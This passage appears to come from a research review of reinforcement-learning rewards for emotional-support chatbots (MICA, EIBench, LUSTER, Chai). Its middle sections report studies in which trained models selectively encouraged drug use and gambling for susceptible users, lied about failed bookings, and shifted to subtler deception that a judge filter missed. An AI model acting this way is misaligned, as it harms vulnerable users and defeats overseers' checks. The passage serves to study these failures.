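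Based on the evidence in the preprint, the reward clearly favours undeserved approval in some scenarios, and the policy's behaviour changed in a way consistent with having learned to give it. The strategy curves can't establish how often the policy does this, because they combine all eight wishes and don't separate acknowledging a user's feeling from agreeing with the user's account. A direct test would keep the user's wish and tone the same, change the facts so that the user is plainly at fault, and compare how often the policy clears them of blame before and after training.

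## Credit for each reply or for the whole conversation: MICA and EIBench

RLVER's policy receives one score at the end of a conversation, so a reply that annoyed the user gets the same credit as the one that helped most. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. The errors in credit partly cancel over many conversations, because replies that usually help appear more often in conversations that end well, but learning this way is slow.

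### Why replies are hard to compare

GRPO compares a conversation with other conversations on the same scenario. Comparing single replies this way would require several replies to the same message, but after the first turn the user's messages differ between rollouts. In one rollout, the policy asked about last year, and the woman whose sister forgot her birthday is describing it. In another, the policy called her sister selfish, and she is drafting an angry text. If the third reply gets a better reaction in the first rollout, the reply may be better, or the woman may already have been in a better mood.

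Developers could try several replies at every turn, but four replies at each of eight turns lead to 4⁸, or 65,536, conversations for a single scenario. AFlow's search stays manageable because it chooses among a few strategies and looks at most three turns ahead. PPO avoids branching by relying on a value function, but the function's prediction errors can build up in long conversations.

### A judge's estimate of what the user still needs

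In *MICA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) credit each reply for how far it moves the simulated user towards having their needs met. They work at NatureSelect, the company behind Echo-N1. Their simulated users come from an evaluation framework that some of the team helped build.

*EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user's state with three numbers, for how much the user still needs understanding (cognitive), comfort (affective) and help in moving forward (proactive). When all three are zero, the user needs nothing more. CARE's rubrics use the same three kinds of empathy.

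A judge model rates the starting needs using a rubric. During the conversation, it marks progress or setbacks on each dimension and cites evidence from the text. A fixed rule then turns these marks into changes in the three numbers. The simulated user and the director are separate roles, each with its own instructions. The director steers the simulation, for example by releasing a memory that the user can bring up. The same language model can fill all three roles. In RLVER, by contrast, the simulated user reports its own emotion score.

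Zhang, Zhan and colleagues tested whether empty warmth could earn a high score on their measure of movement in the direction of the user's unmet needs. They replaced 98 replies with emotional platitudes, motivational slogans or psychological jargon, and the score fell in 81.6% of cases. They called these replacements sycophantic, but all three types are hollow support. The test didn't specifically cover replies that wrongly take the user's side in a quarrel, so it is weak evidence about reflexive validation. In addition, MICA trains on a different quantity from the score tested, though both are calculated from the same state.

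### Rewarding progress

MICA's reward treats the three numbers as coordinates and measures the distance to zero:

distance = √(cognitive² + affective² + proactive²)

reward for a reply = distance before the reply − distance after it

Suppose the woman starts at (6, 8, 0), meaning she has some need to be understood, a greater need for comfort and no need for help taking action. Her distance is √(36 + 64) = 10. An unusually good reply brings her to (3, 4, 0), where the distance is 5, so the reply earns a reward of 10 − 5 = 5.

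The formula gives the most reward for reducing the largest need. From (6, 8, 0), reducing the affective number by one earns about 0.78, compared with about 0.57 for the cognitive number.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues also tried basing the reward on the distance itself instead of the change in distance. That reward scores a poor reply to someone who is nearly content above a good reply to someone who is very upset. When they compared all the replies in a group together, Qwen3-8B reached an overall EMPA score of 18.2 with the reward based on distance and 38.5 with the one based on change.

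Without discounting, the rewards in a conversation add up to the total progress. If the distance goes from 10 to 8 to 9 to 4, the rewards are 2, −1 and 5, which sum to 6, the same as 10 − 4. A policy therefore gains nothing by upsetting someone and then comforting them. The total also can't exceed the starting distance, however long the conversation lasts, which helps guard against engagement-seeking.

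The GRPO baseline in *MICA* adds up the same rewards as the paper's own method and uses the total as a single score for the conversation. Because both methods use the same measure of the user's progress, comparing them mainly shows the effect of how they divide credit among the replies.

### Immediate and delayed credit

Suppose those three rewards were for acknowledging the woman's hurt, asking whether her sister might be hurt too, and helping to plan a phone call. The question upset the woman a little and earned −1, but it may have made the call possible.

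MICA accounts for this with a return, which adds later rewards to the reply's own and discounts them by 5% per turn. The return for the question is

−1 + 0.95 × 5 = 3.75

The algorithm then makes two comparisons, using four rollouts of the same scenario. It compares each reply's return with the returns at the same turn in the other rollouts, because returns in the training data tended to rise with the turn number. It compares the reply's immediate reward with the immediate rewards for all replies in all four rollouts, because these had no such trend. Each comparison subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, as GRPO does, and the final advantage is the average of the two results.

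If the four returns at the second turn are 3.75, 2.75, 1.75 and 0.75, the question gets +1.34 for its return. If the immediate rewards across the group have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, it gets −1 for its immediate effect. The average of the two is +0.17, so training makes the question slightly more likely, whereas immediate credit alone would have made it less likely.

This doesn't fully solve the problem. The four second replies still answer different messages, and the question gets credit for the phone call even if it didn't contribute to it. The method is a workable approximation, attractive mainly because it needs no extra conversations and no value function.

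### How much MICA gained

Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained four models on 727 scenarios, with the open model Qwen3-235B as both simulated user and judge. They tested the models on EMPA's 30 private cases, where Gemini 2.5 Pro plays both roles and the model being tested has up to 45 turns. Scores for the trained models are averages over three random seeds.

| Model | Before training | GRPO, one score per conversation | Immediate turn rewards only | MICA | Cases passed before and after MICA |
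|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 | 0 and 8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 | 0 and 8.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 | 12 and 20.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 | 19 and 26.3 |

MICA did better than GRPO at every model size, by 8 to 30 points. The largest trained model came close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older commercial model that scored 85.1. The column for immediate turn rewards shows results from a simpler algorithm that compares each reply's reward with all the others in the training batch. This algorithm achieved about three quarters of MICA's advantage over GRPO for the smallest model and roughly half for the others. Much of the benefit therefore came from scoring replies separately, and MICA's more elaborate mixture added the rest.

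The smaller models still failed most cases. During training, the reward levelled off at about −5 for Qwen3-8B and about 0 for Qwen2.5-7B. The paper doesn't define the plotted reward precisely, but if it is the total for a conversation, the average simulated user ended no closer to having their needs met than at the start, even after training.

The researchers also replaced the training judge with two other models, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-4.7, while Qwen3-235B continued to play the user. The final EMPA score varied by at most 2.7 points for any policy. MiniMax gave consistently higher rewards than the other judges, but this mattered little because the algorithm subtracts averages. Training therefore depends on which replies a judge considers better, and the judges mostly agreed on that. The test is good evidence that the choice of judge model matters little, but all the judges applied the same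 rubric, so it doesn't show whether that rubric describes good support.

The judge's marks can also do little to distinguish one affirming reply from another. In the paper's sample conversation, a simulated user has learned to parallel park, and the policy praises them over 12 turns. Eleven of the 12 replies, including "That's awesome! I knew you could do it", get one point of progress on every dimension. The exception calls the user's driving licence a "medal". The praise is harmless in this conversation.

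In one experiment relevant to engagement-seeking, the average test conversation grew from 26.9 to 32.3 turns when the researchers shifted the weight from immediate rewards to returns. They consider this desirable because support often takes time. Part of the increase could come from fewer conversations being cut short, since the test stops when the user's state worsens for five turns in a row. The cap on total reward makes it unlikely that the policy was simply prolonging conversations, but the researchers didn't check whether the users needed the extra turns.

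### EIBench and its anchors

EIBench, published in June 2026, covers a wider range of situations. It has 2,009 training scenarios, which Gemini 3.1 Pro generated from keywords and other prompts that Zhu and colleagues supplied, and 213 test scenarios based on situations that people wrote or collected. The scenarios fall into four types:

| Scene type | What the policy has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
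| Support | Comfort someone after a bad event | The user lost a job after eight years and hasn't told the family |
| Defense | Keep a boundary while the user pushes against it | The user demands a refund after the deadline |
| Repair | Rebuild trust after the policy's own mistake | The policy plays a partner who forgot an anniversary |
| Charm | Start a friendly conversation with a stranger | The policy plays a student greeting a reserved new roommate |

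The simulated user has two scores from 0 to 100. One measures negative emotion, such as anger or despair, and the other, the relational state, measures trust and willingness to engage. After each reply, the simulator writes a short reflection and changes both scores, usually by no more than 8 points. Its instructions tell it not to accept an apology or a solution too quickly.

A 20-point fall in anger may be easy to achieve in one scenario and hard in another, so each scenario has three anchors: the scores at the start, after a realistic success and after a clear failure. On each axis, reaching the success anchor is worth +1 and reaching the failure anchor −1, with proportional values in between. The outcome is the average of the two axis values, which the published results multiply by 100.

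Suppose a user's negative emotion starts at 70, with success at 40 and failure at 100. Their relational state starts at 20, with success at 50 and failure at 0. If the user ends with negative emotion at 55 and relational state at 10, they are halfway to success on emotion and halfway to failure on the relationship, so the outcome is (0.5 − 0.5) / 2 = 0. RLVER's single emotion score would make it harder to see that the user had become calmer but less trusting.

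### Centring the turn rewards

The outcome is the only score that EIBench uses for evaluation. For training, Zhu and colleagues also reward each reply for its immediate effect:

turn reward = (fall in negative emotion + rise in relational state) / 200

They start with GRPO's advantage for the whole conversation and adjust it for each reply:

advantage of a reply = advantage of the conversation + 15 × (turn reward − average turn reward in that conversation)

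Subtracting the average is called centring. The weight is 15 because the turn rewards typically differ from their average by only about a hundredth.

In an example two-turn conversation with the woman, the policy first asks whether her sister might be hurt too. Her negative emotion rises by 4 and her relational state falls by 2, so the turn reward is −6/200 = −0.03. The policy then suggests how to open a phone call. Her negative emotion falls by 8 and her relational state rises by 6, so the reward is 14/200 = 0.07. The average turn reward is 0.02. Suppose the conversation as a whole did better than the others in its group and has an advantage of +0.5.

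| Reply | Turn reward | Centred and multiplied by 15 | Final advantage | Without centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about her sister | −0.03 | −0.75 | −0.25 | +0.05 |
| Suggestion for the call | 0.07 | +0.75 | +1.25 | +1.55 |

With centring, the two adjustments cancel, so they move credit from one reply to the other and leave the average advantage at 0.5. Without it, the average would rise to 0.8, because the conversation would get credit again for progress already included in the outcome score.

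The example also shows a weakness, since training would make the question less likely even though it was part of a successful conversation and may have helped set up the suggestion. Zhu and colleagues don't use returns, so a reply gets credit for what it makes possible later only through the conversation's overall advantage.

They trained Qwen3-8B with this method, removed one component at a time, and tested each version with Qwen3-Max, which had also played the users in training:

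| Version | Charm | Defense | Repair | Support | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | +14.6 | −21.4 | −35.9 | −43.3 | −22.4 |
| Full method | +37.8 | +0.2 | +15.6 | +43.5 | +22.4 |
| No turn rewards | +22.6 | −16.0 | −14.1 | −6.2 | −4.9 |
| No centring | +14.2 | −2.0 | +7.8 | +23.6 | +10.0 |
| No floor on the standard deviation | +37.2 | −11.1 | +10.1 | +30.2 | +14.4 |

The outcome reward alone raised the average by 17.5 points, and its training curve stopped improving after about 80 of the 250 steps. The full method scored another 27.3 points higher. This gap is large, but the paper gives only one result per version, so the smaller differences in the table could be partly due to chance.

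The "floor" limits how much GRPO magnifies tiny differences in score. Zhu and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of the scores or by 0.1, whichever is larger, so the best of four conversations that score between 0.50 and 0.53 would get an advantage of +0.15 instead of +1.34.

### Holding a boundary under pressure

Defense scenes address reflexive validation more directly than most tests do, because the user wants something the policy has a reason to refuse. In one scenario, the policy plays Wei, whose close friend Lin is angry with their mutual friend Sam over remarks at a dinner. Lin wants Wei to agree that Sam was out of line and perhaps drop Sam from a weekend plan. Wei wasn't at the dinner and knows that Sam's mother is in hospital, but has promised not to tell anyone. The policy has to make Lin feel heard without taking sides.

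All 15 models that Zhu and colleagues tested scored below zero on these scenes, so on average the simulated user ended worse off than at the start. GPT-5.4 scored −9.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −2.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −14.6, although it had the highest support score, +56.5. Qwen3-Max had the best Defense score, −2.4, but it was also playing the users and tended to favour itself. The trained 8B model reached +0.2, a big improvement on −21.4, but the average user still ended only about where they began.

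The score depends only on the user's emotion and relational state, so a negative score doesn't mean the model gave in. In the paper's refund example, a customer asks for their money back 35 days after a purchase with a 14-day limit. The untrained 8B model repeats the rule each time and never gives in. The customer gets angrier, and the outcome is −0.81. The trained model asks what went wrong, promises to log a request for the missing feature, and offers a credit for the wasted time. The outcome is +0.38.

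The second approach is better customer service if the company allows the credit. Zhu and colleagues describe it as fitting the company's policy. But they describe no separate check that a model stayed within its limits, so a promise it had no authority to make might have calmed the customer just as well. Lin's case is similar. In the simulator's instructions, she wants agreement and action, or at least full confirmation that she isn't overreacting. If the model replied, "You're right about Sam, I'll take him off the list," her anger would probably fall and her trust rise.

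The simulator has some safeguards against empty agreement. Lin doesn't soften during the first few turns, and vague niceties earn little from an angry user. These rules make her harder to please, but the reward still doesn't depend on whether Wei was fair to Sam. An additional grader could check whether the policy followed its instructions. Without that check, +0.2 shows that the trained model left users calmer than the untrained one did, but not how often it followed those instructions.

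### Comparing several replies to the same message

A third method deals with the changing situation by comparing only replies to the same point in a conversation. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained a system called LUSTER to answer requests for information and make bookings for trains, hotels and restaurants. At each turn, the policy writes six alternative replies, and a simulated user reacts to each. A positive emotion counts as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. The "emotion advantage" of a reply is the difference between its value and the average of the six, divided by the standard deviation of the six values.

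If two replies please the user, three leave them neutral and one annoys them, the average reward is 1/6 and the standard deviation is about 0.69. The advantages are about +1.21 for each pleasing reply, −0.24 for each neutral one and −1.70 for the annoying one. The neutral replies get a negative advantage because the pleasing replies raise the average above zero.

The software picks one of the six replies at random to continue the conversation. Eight turns require 48 replies, while following every branch would produce 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, conversations. The comparison is fairer than MICA's because all six replies answer the same person in the same mood. However, it covers only the user's next reaction, and the simulator's reactions are unreliable. The simulator scored only 52.1 out of 100 on a standard measure of how well it predicts emotions.

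Feng and colleagues knew that pleasing a customer is not the same as finding the right train. They therefore trained separate networks to estimate whether the whole task would succeed, and combined the two signals. They also tried each one alone, starting from a Llama model with three billion parameters that had learned to recognize emotions by imitation:

| Reward | Task success | Average sentiment (−1 to 1) | Wrong or missing details |
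|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Emotion only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Task success only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

With the emotion reward alone, simulated users were happiest, but the system completed fewer tasks and made more factual errors. Feng and colleagues suggest that a reply can please the simulated user even when its information is invented or incomplete. With a Phi model, however, the emotion reward raised task success from 47.5% to 49.8%. Booking a train is also much simpler than helping someone through a family quarrel, but software can check whether the user got what they asked for. The emotional support systems here have no such check, so a similar loss in usefulness could go unnoticed.

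### Instant comfort and slower help

Rewarding each turn could teach a policy to prefer replies that feel good immediately. The question about the woman's sister loses credit under EIBench's method, and LUSTER's emotion advantage would rank it below almost any soothing reply. MICA's returns reduce this risk somewhat, but only for benefits that appear before the conversation ends.

The available results don't show that immediate credit consistently hurts performance. Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained versions of MICA with only one of its two comparisons. Returns did better than immediate rewards for Qwen2.5-7B (54.5 to 50.8) but worse for Qwen3-8B (36.1 to 38.5). The mixture beat both, which suggests that each contributes something useful. But the EMPA judge in the final test measured the same kind of progress as the judge in training, so the test won't reveal it if both undervalue a difficult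 question.

RLVER is the main evidence that rewards for each turn may not be necessary. Training with only a final score raised Qwen2.5-7B from 13.3 to 79.2 on RLVER's benchmark, while GRPO with one score per conversation raised the same model only from 15.7 to 28.2 on EMPA. These gains can't be compared directly because the benchmarks are too different. RLVER also tested the model with the simulator used in training, while the EMPA test used a different one.

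The difficulty of the simulated users may explain part of the contrast. RLVER's standard users often respond well to general encouragement, so even a weak policy will have some conversations that end well and some that don't, and their final scores will differ. EIBench's users take longer to warm to the supporter. If all the conversations in a group end badly, their final scores may be nearly identical, but turn rewards can still show which replies helped. This would fit RLVER's experiment with stricter users, in which training on the final score worked much less well. Adding turn rewards to that experiment would help test this explanation.

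More precise credit also helps a policy learn whatever the simulated user rewards. Suppose the woman who revealed her sister's secret cheers up when told "You did nothing wrong." A turn reward gives that reply most of the credit for her improved mood, while a final reward spreads the credit over the whole conversation, including the replies that asked what had happened.

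## Simulated therapy chats rewarded by user approval

RLVER's reward favours undeserved approval in some scenarios, but its preprint doesn't test whether the policy learned to give that approval selectively to the users who want it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested something close to this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024, later at ICLR 2025), with a different reward, the approval of simulated users. The researchers decided in advance which users would approve of harmful replies, which makes the study useful as a controlled experiment.

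### The four settings

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, divided among four settings:

| Setting | Situation | Replies per conversation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | The user is tempted by something self-destructive | 1 | To encourage it |
| Action-advice | The user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | 2 | To play down the risks |
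| Booking-assistance | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | 2 | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Political-questions | The user asks about a political topic and reveals a view | 1 | To agree strongly |

Therapy-talk supplied 76,800 of the openings. Each user has one of 12 problems, such as gambling, drinking, overspending, theft or violence. The policy first reads notes presented as its memory of earlier sessions. The notes cover the person's job, history, habits of thought and character traits. The policy then reads one message and writes one reply.

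Llama-3-8B-Instruct provides the feedback by predicting how the user would rate the reply from 1 to 10. Its instructions describe a user with a spending problem, for example, as someone who either "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend" or would like to be told not to. Williams and colleagues call the first kind of user "gameable", meaning that a model can get positive feedback from them through harmful behavior. The reward is the average rating, weighted by the probability that Llama gives each number. If it gives 7 a probability of 50%, 8 a probability of 30% and 9 a probability of 20%, the reward is 7.7.

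### Turning ratings into training

Companies usually collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply. To imitate this, the software labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as approved and the lowest-rated sixteenth as disapproved, and ignored the rest. A batch of 160 conversations therefore gave ten of each.

The training algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), makes approved replies more probable and disapproved ones less probable, and it doesn't need two replies to the same message to compare. The researchers then ran new conversations with the updated policy and repeated the cycle until the reward stopped rising.

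Most of the experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe. At first it almost always behaved well, except in some action-advice conversations. When every user was susceptible, harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy-talk example, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for tickets. The trained model praised the plan and gave advice on how to avoid being noticed. Harmful behaviour also increased significantly in Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

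### Two users, two kinds of advice

Not everyone in a therapy chat wants encouragement to do something self-destructive, so Williams and colleagues mixed users who do with users who don't. The notes described the first group, the susceptible users, as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The policy learned to encourage the susceptible users and give the others appropriate advice. This still happened when only 2% of users were susceptible, the smallest share they report, and the effect showed little sign of weakening as the share fell.

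In one comparison, the user was a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. His message was the same both times, and only his character traits in the notes differed. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model told him he needed a small dose to get through the week. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it praised him for going three days without the drug and suggested exercise or meditation.

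The word "gullible" could have given the policy an unfairly strong hint, so the researchers tried other cues in tests where half the users were susceptible. In one version, the groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the policy learned to encourage the users who liked red. In another, both groups began with identical messages and notes, so the policy could tell them apart only by how they continued the conversation. It made more mistakes in that version, where 75% of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, as were 20% of those with the other users.

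In a post about the experiment, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers argue that the number of susceptible users may matter more than their share. If a million people rated a chatbot and only 0.1% were susceptible, it would still have a thousand susceptible users to learn from. This is plausible, but the experiment varied the share and did not test the number separately.

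### Safety data and a judge that vetoes

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round, using two public datasets in which people had compared safer and less safe replies. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy-talk, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data.

The next experiments used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. The filter used a yes-or-no question, a long list of principles, or a five-point harm scale that rejected any conversation scoring above 2. Another version used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm and worked better than safety data, but no version was clearly best.

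Filtering conversations with a judge failed for different reasons in different settings. In booking-assistance, the judge caught lies about successful bookings, so the policy learned to cast doubt on the trip instead. The judge often missed this, although its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception. In therapy-talk, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the policy still learned to write harmful replies.

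In their post, the researchers suggest that the policy may extrapolate from small differences among the examples that pass the filter, though they haven't shown this. Suppose the judge allows both "It's your money, so it's your decision" and "Could you wait until payday?" If a user with a spending problem always prefers the first, training makes the policy more permissive, and it may eventually say "Buy it, you deserve it" without having trained on any such reply. If this explanation is right, a judge that removes only clear violations would also protect poorly against reflexive validation, because each step towards endorsement can look harmless.

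### Why the standard tests missed it

The researchers ran two sycophancy tests on the trained models. The first checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer. The second checks whether the model's feedback on a poem, an argument or a solution to a math problem becomes more positive when the user claims to like the work. A third test measures how often the model completes sentences in a toxic way.

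Scores got slightly worse after training on therapy-talk or political-questions when all the users were susceptible. When only 2% of the therapy-talk users were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores but left most of the harmful behaviour in place, so a developer relying on these tests could have concluded that it had worked.

One reason is that nothing in the tests indicates a susceptible user. In the discussion under the post, the researchers guess that adding the character traits to the test prompts would reveal much more sycophancy. The tests also measure a different behaviour, since a model that refuses to change its answer to a quiz question can still approve of someone's plan to gamble. Developers therefore need tests that resemble the training conversations and include the people most likely to be harmed. *Evaluating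 Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) takes a more direct approach by measuring how conversations with a model change people's beliefs and behaviour in finance, health and public policy.

Reading the policy's reasoning isn't a reliable alternative. Williams and colleagues asked a trained therapy-talk model to write out its reasons before replying, which it hadn't done in training. It usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, thousands of doctors were certain, according to the notes, that the user would die if he took methamphetamine, yet only one of 20 responses advised against it. The instructions pressed the model hard to explain its motives, and such explanations may not reflect how it reaches a reply. Still, the thinking step in RLVER could contain similarly caring reasons for telling someone what they want to hear.

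### The objection that the users were scripted

The susceptible users approved of harmful replies because the researchers had instructed the feedback model to approve of them. The experiment therefore can't show how many real people would give a thumbs-up to advice that hurts them, or how consistently. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the setup are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always fails, and users in the action-advice environment always have a good experience if they take the harmful action.

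They reply that their argument holds even if only a small minority of real users behave this way, because the policy learned to find such users when they made up 2% of the total. They add that people might do so because they like having their opinions confirmed, rate a reply before its consequences appear, or fail to notice that the chatbot has lied. A few may want to teach it harmful behaviour. The researchers didn't test real users, partly for ethical reasons, but they cite another group's experiment in which training on feedback from human annotators taught models to pass off wrong answers as correct.

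The reply is convincing about the share of users but weaker on consistency. A real person who wants permission to drink may thank the chatbot one day and resent it the next, which would make the pattern harder to learn. Still, there is some evidence that real feedback is biased. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the training of commercial chatbots, reports that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and concludes that models of such signals are too easy to exploit as a direct reward.

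Simulated users may also be too agreeable without being scripted to be. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that people were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the models. This matters little for therapy-talk, where the user writes only one message before the policy replies, but it could distort training on longer conversations.

### The same settings with a different algorithm

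In the closest follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 open models on three of the four settings, leaving out booking-assistance. Half the users were susceptible. The models had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and were no newer than Llama 3, so the study mainly tests a different algorithm, GRPO.

The choice of algorithm could affect whether a model learns harmful replies. KTO picked the ten best conversations out of 160 with different users, so training could reinforce a harmful reply that appeared in only one of the 160, if it scored well. GRPO compared five replies to the same message, so a harmful reply had to appear among those five to be reinforced. A model whose safety training makes such replies very rare would have less chance to learn them with GRPO.

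Harmful targeting still appeared, but the effect of model size depended on the setting. The table gives rank correlations (from −1 to 1) with the largest gap during training in harm between susceptible users and others. The sycophancy test took place before training, and higher scores mean less sycophancy.

| Setting | Model size | Sycophancy test score |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | −0.84 | +0.31 |
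| Action-advice | +0.81 | −0.87 |
| Political-questions | +0.72 | −0.57 |

Larger models did less selective harm in therapy-talk but more in the other two settings. The sycophancy test predicted harm well in action-advice, but its correlation with harm in therapy-talk was weak and not statistically significant.

To find out why size had opposite effects, Eshuijs and colleagues changed action-advice step by step. Telling the policy that it was a therapist alone removed the link between larger size and more harm. The results came close to those of therapy-talk once the notes also described the user as vulnerable and the two groups no longer differed in writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning, but they are also better at noticing when a user's message seeks validation. That is a concern for supportive chatbots, which can pick up on a new user's tone but have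 no notes about that user.

Two models without safety training did about as much selective harm in therapy-talk as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size as those two did little or none. Safety training therefore offered protection, but how much was hard to judge in advance. A Qwen model with four billion parameters showed no selective harm at the start of training but ended with more than the two smaller Qwen models.

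In therapy-talk, the harm score explained only about 5% of the variation in reward across replies to susceptible users. Asking questions raised the reward, while cautions, refusals and suggestions to see a professional lowered it. As Eshuijs and colleagues point out, a policy could therefore earn approval safely. But it also had an incentive to stop recommending professional help.

Other experiments found related problems with different rewards:

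- In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a policy trained in conversations with simulated users first improved on MindEval, a test of mental health support, and then got worse while its reward kept rising. One of its habits was stacking several questions in a reply.
- *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) trained a model on medical questions, some of which suggested a wrong diagnosis. As the model learned to exploit its reward, it began to validate patients' worries and write "You're absolutely right" more often, although the reward didn't directly favour such language.
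- *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models on feedback from simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media. Better performance went together with more misaligned behaviour, and two training methods had similar effects on average.

### Would a reported emotion teach the same thing?

An emotion score could have the same effect only if some users felt better after replies that are bad for them. RLVER meets this condition mildly, since about 13% of its training users want to be cleared of blame whether or not they deserve it, compared with as few as 2% susceptible users in therapy-talk. But clearing someone of blame for a quarrel is usually much less harmful than encouraging an addiction, and none of RLVER's eight hidden wishes is for encouragement to do something dangerous.

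The policy would also have to recognize these users. In RLVER it gets no notes about them, but they drop hints over several turns, and the experiment with identical openings suggests that a policy can learn from them. But training over longer conversations is harder. When Williams and colleagues trained with up to ten replies per conversation, training became unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm than training with one or two. RLVER's algorithms could handle conversations of about that length.

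Training can reinforce a reply only if the model sometimes writes it. Safety-trained models rarely encourage drug use, which gave the larger models in therapy-talk some protection against learning to do so. Safety training probably protects much less against replies like "You did nothing wrong", which any chatbot might write to an upset person.

RLVER's emotion score works much like a rating from one of the scripted users in therapy-talk, because it follows a script and comes right after each reply. Emotion scores could in principle be safer than ratings, since a person might dislike being told to wait before cutting off a sister but feel calmer an hour later, or approve of a flattering reply and feel no better.

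RLVER therefore seems to meet the conditions for learning selective endorsement, but mostly not those for learning to encourage self-destructive behaviour. A developer could unintentionally add the missing conditions, for example by including a simulated user with a drinking problem who feels relieved to hear that one more drink won't hurt.

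## Rewards taken from real users: Chai's engagement models and the April 2025 GPT-4o update

Williams and colleagues scripted the simulated users in therapy-talk to reward harmful replies. Companies have also built rewards from the approval and engagement of real people.

### Chai's engagement reward

Chai is an app for chatting with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional people. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, explain how they tried to make its chatbot more engaging. Paying annotators to rank tens of thousands of replies is slow and expensive, and annotators may find it hard to judge how engaging a reply is. The researchers therefore took their labels from things that users were already doing:

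| Label | A reply counts as good if |
|---|---|
| Continuation | The user sends at least a set number of further messages, such as one or two |
| No retry | The user doesn't press the button that asks for a different reply |
| Star rating | The user gives it enough stars out of four (the app asks about 5% of replies) |

They trained a small language model, GPT-2, to predict these labels from the reply and the recent conversation. Its prediction served as the reward.

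Suppose the woman whose sister forgot her birthday is using the app, and the continuation label requires two more messages from the user. The chatbot asks what happened last year, and later suggests calling her sister. She writes "I'll do it now, thanks" and closes the app. The suggestion may have been the most useful thing the chatbot wrote, but it counts as a failure because she sent only one message after it. The earlier question counts as engaging because several of her messages followed it.

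Chai used this reward to choose among the chatbot's replies, not to change its weights. At each turn, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted reward. This is called best-of-N sampling. It isn't reinforcement learning, though Irvine and colleagues describe it as a first step towards training with PPO. It can only choose among replies that the chatbot already writes, but conversations grew by another 13.6% when the software picked from 16 candidates instead of four.

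### Longer conversations and returning users

The researchers tested the reward models by randomly assigning users to a chatbot with or without one. In a 30-day test, they compared three reward models with no reward model at all:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies users retried | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
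| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so all three gains are probably real. The first reward model lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least. Someone may write for an hour and not return, or chat briefly every day for a month, so a company that rewards long conversations won't necessarily get the most loyal users.

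Star ratings were less useful. Users gave 84% of rated replies the full four stars, and a reward model that predicted whether a reply would get four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, well within the margin of error. One that predicted whether a reply would get three or more stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding replies people dislike matters more than seeking out the ones they like best.

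All these figures are relative, and the paper gives no absolute rates. A 30% gain in retention could mean that 13% of users were still active instead of 10%, or 2.6% instead of 2%. The abstract gives an increase in conversation length of up to 70%, but the largest in the results is about 54%, from a test that combined the reward model with a different version of the chatbot. The preprint is visibly unfinished, with the letter X in place of several numbers.

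### What Chai's tests left out

Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether users felt better, slept less or saw their friends more often. They also didn't examine which replies the reward model scored highly. Those replies might have been flattering, suspenseful, romantic or simply coherent. Coherence is quite plausible, because a six-billion-parameter chatbot from 2023 probably wrote many poor replies. The experiment therefore shows that a reward taken from users' behaviour can change how much they use an app, but not that the reward favoured affirmation.

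Conversation length also responds to things unrelated to the quality of support. Adding one second of delay before each reply shortened conversations by 3%.

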